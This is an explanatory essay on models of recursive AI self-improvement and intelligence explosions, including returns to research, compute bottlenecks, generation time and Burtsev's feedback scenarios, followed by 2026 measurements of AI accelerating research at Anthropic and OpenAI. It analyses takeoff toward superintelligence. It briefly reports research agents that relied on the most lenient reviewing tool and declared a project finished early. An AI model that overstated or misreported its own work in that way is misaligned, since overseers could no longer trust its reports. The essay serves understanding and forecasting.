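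Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability from the length of task that AI can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He combines this with an estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks. On his central assumptions, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length doubles. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency, but with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

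Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of runs. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing everything else in the model. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

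Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, a gap that matters for a surviving system. If an AI becomes better than any human at choosing which experiments to run, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe a system that does all the research itself.

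Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that AI becomes very good at AI research without becoming much better at anything else, perhaps because developers lack good training data for other skills. The loop would then sustain itself, but the lineage would still be too uneven to count as superintelligent.

They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of its own development until that part is nearly perfect. For example, if the code that runs a model uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed on that chip. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve some other part. The measured returns could be well above 1 during a spurt and well below 1 a few months later.

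### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. If efficiency doubles, the owner can run twice as many of these AI researchers, but they may have to share the same number of experiments. Some of them could make up for this by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The main dispute about whether software alone can drive an intelligence explosion is over how far that works.

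Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to describe how well labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, as in the standard model. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however much labour is added. An explosion on fixed chips would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as research advances, in which case human researchers could have caused one without AI.

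An elasticity of exactly 1 falls between the two. Labour then counts for a fixed share of the research process, and the loop speeds up only if that share multiplied by λ exceeds β. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, labour's share would have to be more than five-sixths. So even a moderate need for experiments could make the faster loop slow down.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu found that the companies responded by using a lot more computing power per researcher, which suggests that one can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

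Another version of the calculation assumes that researchers need a certain number of experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, rather than a certain amount of computing power. The best models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

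The two results have opposite implications, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They based that ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of "research", but they show how uncertain the ratio is even for one company. Whitfill and Wu admit that if the ratio changed a lot over the years, the second result in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes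 both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

Whether self-improvement can sustain itself depends heavily on how well small experiments predict how large models will behave. If an AGI learned to get reliable answers from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But if self-improvement could continue only while experiments kept getting smaller, the gains would probably run out eventually, because an experiment can't shrink forever.

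A shortage of computing power might not last, because AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several such feedback loops together. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the method records how strongly growth in each input, such as efficiency, chips or data, speeds up growth in each of the others. It then combines these effects into a single number (the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects), and progress accelerates if that number is above 1.

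Under some simplifying assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues reduce this to whether the strengths of the feedback loops add up to more than 1. To use made-up numbers, if the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops that run through the economy add 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither would be strong enough alone. The economic loops are slower because somebody has to sell the AI's services and build the data centres. This delay matters a great deal if someone predicts an explosion within months, but much less if a system survives for decades.

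### Why generation time matters

When λ exceeds β, efficiency in the standard model becomes infinite in a finite time. In the example with β at 0.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 90 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. They use the model because it might describe the earlier part of the curve well. He also argues that singularities are harder to get than the model suggests, even in theory.

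AI development happens in steps, but the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, an AI finds a better training method, somebody trains a new model with it, and only then can the new model do research. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the *generation time*.

If every generation takes six months, only ten fit into five years. Even if each is a million times better than the last, ten finite improvements produce a finite result. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must fall towards zero.

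The time each generation takes must also fall fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which it does. Suppose AIs work on making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The total time approaches four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. If the generations instead took 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would pass four years at the 31st generation and keep growing without limit, so there would be no singularity, however much each generation improved.

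If the generation time falls fast enough, a singularity will still occur even if each improvement is smaller than the last, as long as their total grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this is only a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better methods of training large models take months to develop. A replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

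Solomonoff's example shows what happens when generation time stops falling. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before. From then on, each takes three months, so speed rises 16-fold every year. This is ordinary exponential growth and never becomes infinite. But it produces a thousandfold gain after five and a quarter years, compared with just under four if the doublings had kept getting shorter. The limit removes the singularity and delays the thousandfold gain by only 15 months. (Solomonoff's example is generous in another way, because it ignores the growing amount of labour that faster chips have required.)

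Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold if generation time has a minimum. At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

This last phase could end with a pre-superintelligent system. Ord points out that the kind of chip, the kind of algorithm, the available training data or some weakness in the AI that started the explosion could stop it well before the limits of intelligence itself, where people often assume it would stop. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels. Genewein and colleagues note that growth of this sort usually bends into an S-shaped curve in the real world, and that nobody knows where the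 bend will come for AI research.

Ord's analysis also implies that no measurement over a few years, including the estimates of returns, can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop. Suppose that some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, growth would accelerate forever without reaching a singularity, although under the standard model a rising growth rate leads to one. Ord suggests that it could be good policy to make AI companies report their generation times, which would show how much shorter the loop has become.

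A measure of an AI's performance can have a real singularity without the AI becoming superintelligent. Suppose engineers measure an AI by the average time between its mistakes. If the AI stops making mistakes at a particular kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but only because its accuracy has reached 100%. A surviving AGI could become perfectly reliable at routine office work and be no better at physics.

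Progress can be rapid without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a lineage thirty years from superintelligence at the human pace would reach it in three.

### From 72 years to less than six months

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a related model to show how much the strength of the feedback could matter. Its central quantity resembles an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. This quantity compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. Some of the benefit is lost, for example when an idea fails its tests or a company never uses it.

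Suppose an improvement makes research 3% more productive, two-thirds of this benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 2 (two-thirds of 3%, divided by 1%). Small gains grow from one generation to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

As in the standard model, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing whether gains grow or fade. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can double no faster than every six months, however much research the company does in the meantime.

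Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback. On a scale of capability, he put today's AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1. He assumed that an improvement takes half a year to affect research, and set the basic pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

| Scenario | Strength of feedback | Years from 2026 to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
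|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev says nobody has measured the strength of the feedback directly, and he chose the values to produce different kinds of outcome. He also chose the positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale. Moving superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.9 would lengthen the interval without feedback from 72 years to 192.

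All five scenarios reach superintelligence because Burtsev placed it below the limit of the current approach. The model therefore can't show that a surviving system will get there, only how long it might take if nothing prevents it. If superintelligence were above the limit, progress would level off before reaching it in every scenario, and stronger feedback would only make progress level off sooner. A new approach could then raise the limit and start another period of rapid growth. Burtsev expects there could be several such periods, with lulls between them.

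Under those assumptions, the scenario with weak self-amplification is the most relevant to a stalled takeoff. Its reproduction number rises slightly above 1, then falls back below 1 well before AGI arrives. From then on, each gain leads to a smaller one. Yet superintelligence follows AGI in about 12 years, compared with 72 without feedback, because the AI keeps its earlier gains and continues to help with research.

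Burtsev also considers what happens if the hardware can't keep up. In one version of the weak scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. When AGI arrives, the supply is twice what AGI needs, and it grows by about 28% a year. Better software alone would still produce a superintelligence after 12 years, but it would take about four more years before anyone had enough computing power to run it.

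The analysis so far assumes that the AI improves only through its own research, but Burtsev also models groups of developers who learn from each other. In one example, none of three developers has a reproduction number above 1 on its own, but together they pass that threshold because each makes good use of the others' discoveries. Superintelligence then arrives 2.8 years after AGI, compared with 6.1 years when three developers keep most of their discoveries to themselves. A surviving AGI whose own self-improvement was fading could likewise improve if its owner kept retraining it with methods that other people's AIs had found.

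## Whether AI is speeding up AI research: the measurements so far

Nobody has directly measured the strength of the self-improvement loop, but AI companies and outside researchers now publish figures that bear on it. Some measure how much of the research AI does, others how much faster people work with its help, and a few how much faster AI capability grows. One of these can easily rise without the others, though headlines tend to present them all as signs of the same thing. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code and the engineers finish their tasks three times as fast, but they still have to wait to test every new idea on the same busy chips. The company's models might improve no faster than before.

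Only faster growth in capability shows that AI is speeding up its own improvement. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a bigger role for AI in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of Claude's role in its AI research. By the company's count, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work it led. In a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

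Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a weakness. If a newer Claude is more likely than an older one to rate a contribution as "leading", the share will rise even if the work stays the same. That probably doesn't explain all of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the exact figure deserves little weight until people outside the company have rated a sample of the same work.

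In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a different claim, that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, the ratio was below one. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

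eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps one answer, the total includes all four agents' time even though only one bug gets fixed.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to research to communicating the results. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. Over the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. "Intern" therefore seems a fair name for the system, provided it is understood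 to work under human direction.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had received a "High" rating for its ability to improve AI, while its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the card as calling Astra the first model OpenAI has released that meets this threshold.

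The rating draws on five tests. In one, the model gets the code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and must work out what went wrong. Another measures how far the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy, and thezvi saw a huge jump on this one. He doubts that the five tests are enough to give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. The tests measure what a model can do when asked, so even perfect scores wouldn't show whether OpenAI's research had become faster.

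### How much faster researchers work

The largest figures come from researchers' own estimates. METR polled Anthropic's staff informally on Slack and interviewed some of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those with access to the company's best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

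METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's two reasons: people answered without much effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. People can also overestimate the gain. An engineer might ask Claude for a tool that would have taken her a week to write, then credit Claude with a week's work, even though she would never have bothered to write the tool without AI.

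Even if everyone answered accurately, the company as a whole could have gained much less. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes only about 1.85 times as fast. Something like this has already happened with Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

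OpenAI's records of what its researchers did are better evidence than their impressions, but they are not easy to interpret. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. However, its computing power had also grown a lot, so nobody can tell from this how many of the extra experiments were due to AI. Researchers also asked for less help. Posts to one of the main technical support channels fell, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind figures like these, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

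In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI agents do research without a human researcher. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credits and open web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

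The agents read the literature, set up their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results without help. They were bad at deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and at noticing when an idea had failed. When they reviewed their own drafts, they never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but they mostly carried on in the same direction. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Both used less than half of their budgets, and one declared its project finished seven hours early.

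The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers had written rival papers on the same questions, so the scores are a rough guide at best. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released better models. Still, the agents' failures help explain why OpenAI's agents do so little high-level planning. An AI that can run a hundred experiments is very useful to a researcher, even if the researcher has to decide which ones are worth running.

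Naam finds the same weakness in OpenAI's data. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. At that rate, they would finish a project of ten such tasks in a row about 22% of the time if no mistake could be corrected. Naam estimates that the longest tasks the models completed unaided 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that the models did no better in July than their average for the year so far.

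Benchmarks suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolates from Epoch AI's index to get about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, 44 times OpenAI's figure. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks imply.

His comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Researchers don't give agents self-contained tasks like those in a benchmark, and a researcher who steps in may only be saving time on a job the agent would have finished. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide progress. OpenAI did find that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but it counted tasks in which somebody had helped. So the agents became better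 assistants, but it's unclear whether they became better at working alone.

AI may be able to speed up research just by assisting researchers. It could double a laboratory's rate of progress without ever finishing a long project by itself, just as a microscope speeds up biologists' work.

### How much faster capability grows

The best evidence on capability comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The company gave METR data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

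METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for faults in the index as well as scatter in the scores.

The growth of training compute had not sped up, so METR was confident that the faster pace did not have an ordinary cause, such as a sudden increase in computing power. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). Researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

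Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that outsiders can't use. These internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump with the same pace before and after it, though thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could do so. The internal models also explain why estimates of the speed-up have risen. The estimate was 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had not yet released.

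The result surprised several people who follow AI closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The finding is somewhat more believable because it went against METR's expectations, which makes it harder to attribute to wishful thinking.

However, outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), on the grounds that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that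 it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Raising that baseline by 25%, for example, would reduce the speed-up from 1.9 times to about 1.5. But the estimate could be too low for the coming months if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up again.

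Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. In his post on GPT-6.2, thezvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's version of the index, but that the two companies' newest models now score about the same. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already found, which would raise Anthropic's pace without advancing the frontier.

Epoch AI's index has not shown a doubling. Its leading score was still rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026. Todd has no definite explanation for the difference in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which the AI takes a series of actions to reach a goal, while top scores on Epoch AI's index depend more on progress in mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he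 thinks coding and agentic skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. That is a good reason to take it seriously as an early warning, but not to treat it as a measure of AI in general.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of METR's time horizons (the length of task an AI can complete half the time). A horizon that doubled every four months would count as steady progress on this scale, even though its length in hours would grow faster and faster.

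METR's report covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has itself published a measure called log-perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, and an unreleased OpenAI model is better still. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once its log-perplexity fell to about 0.76. Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same text and got 0.819, so companies can compare results if they are willing to share them.

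The measure behind this apparent acceleration covers only the first stage of training. It would have shown almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025, when OpenAI's models improved enormously because of the company's work on later stages. The test text is also fairly small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The measure also doesn't separate gains due to AI's research from gains due to more chips.

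### A faster pace and a loop that sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research without causing it to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for the feedback loop to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers' reports suggested only about 9%. Naam is much more pessimistic, calculating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

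On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, Naam's range would mean each point makes research only about 1.5% to 3% more productive. Most of the difference may depend on whether one believes engineers' reports of their own productivity.

METR's results allow a rough check. Suppose a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on Epoch AI's, and the earlier pace was 15 points a year. At 1.9 times that pace, Anthropic's models would have gained about 28 points in a year. If AI sped up research to 1.7 times its earlier speed over the same period, each point made research about 2% more productive. That is roughly a seventh of what the loop requires, and well within Naam's range.

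The Slack polls give a higher figure. Staff's estimates of their productivity doubled between the two polls, which were a few months apart. At Anthropic's recent pace, models gain five points in about two months. If the polls were four months apart, the models gained nearly ten points and productivity rose by about 7% a point. The loop needs about 15% a point, or a doubling every five points, so it would fall short by about half even if the staff's estimates are right.

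These calculations could easily be off by a factor of two. METR's 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the effect in October was probably larger. If the returns to research are closer to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models than to the value of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, each point needs to add only about 8%. But 2% would be enough only if several such corrections all went in the same direction.

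Forecasts based on this evidence differ widely. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its answer. thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement hasn't been reached and is not inevitable. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but with diminishing returns, and he doubts that it will run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

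This disagreement matters less for what a surviving system eventually becomes than for what happens next year. Noah Smith, who published Naam's post, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way, because capabilities are already improving quickly.

### Whether takeoff has begun

The published evidence doesn't show that takeoff has begun under the working definition, which requires six months of frontier progress at no less than twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI's index, which the definition uses to measure progress, was still rising at the baseline rate in August 2026. Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is slightly below the threshold and describes only one company.

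But takeoff may have begun even though no one can show it yet. A yearly average of 1.9 could be six months at 1.5 followed by six at 2.3. In that case, Anthropic would have passed the threshold in about April 2026 and stayed above it for the required six months. If its internal models were also the best in the world, the frontier would have passed the threshold too. Epoch AI would find out only when Anthropic released them or something equally good.

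The doubt is mainly about the pace of progress, and the cause of the acceleration is closer to settled. If METR is right that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, then most of the extra progress would disappear without AI, as the working definition requires.

Anthropic has had to make a similar judgment about its own models. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Days later, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model didn't trigger the risk category Autonomy Threat Model 2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic can't be confident of this when METR's estimate runs up to three times the earlier pace. The estimate is for a later internal model, but he considers it reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. METR's central estimate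 is below two, which supports Anthropic's conclusion, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to be certain that the true figure is below two.

A few figures would change the answer:

| Figure | Latest value | What would show that takeoff had begun |
|---|---|---|
| Leading score on Epoch AI's index | Rising by about 15 points a year (August 2026) | A rise of at least 15 points in six months, mainly because of AI's research |
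| Pace at Anthropic, as METR measured it | 1.9 times the earlier rate, averaged over a year | At least twice the earlier rate for six months, in models that lead the field |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80%, very uncertain | More than half, once the pace has doubled |

Anthropic's figure would be the easiest to improve. The company could publish its pace for each half of the year, which would reveal much less about its methods than the passages it removed from METR's report. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would soon release its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google would help show whether Anthropic was catching up or the whole frontier was speeding up.

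Deliberate pauses could also keep the pace below the threshold, but only if they cover enough of the research. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, and the total hardly changed.
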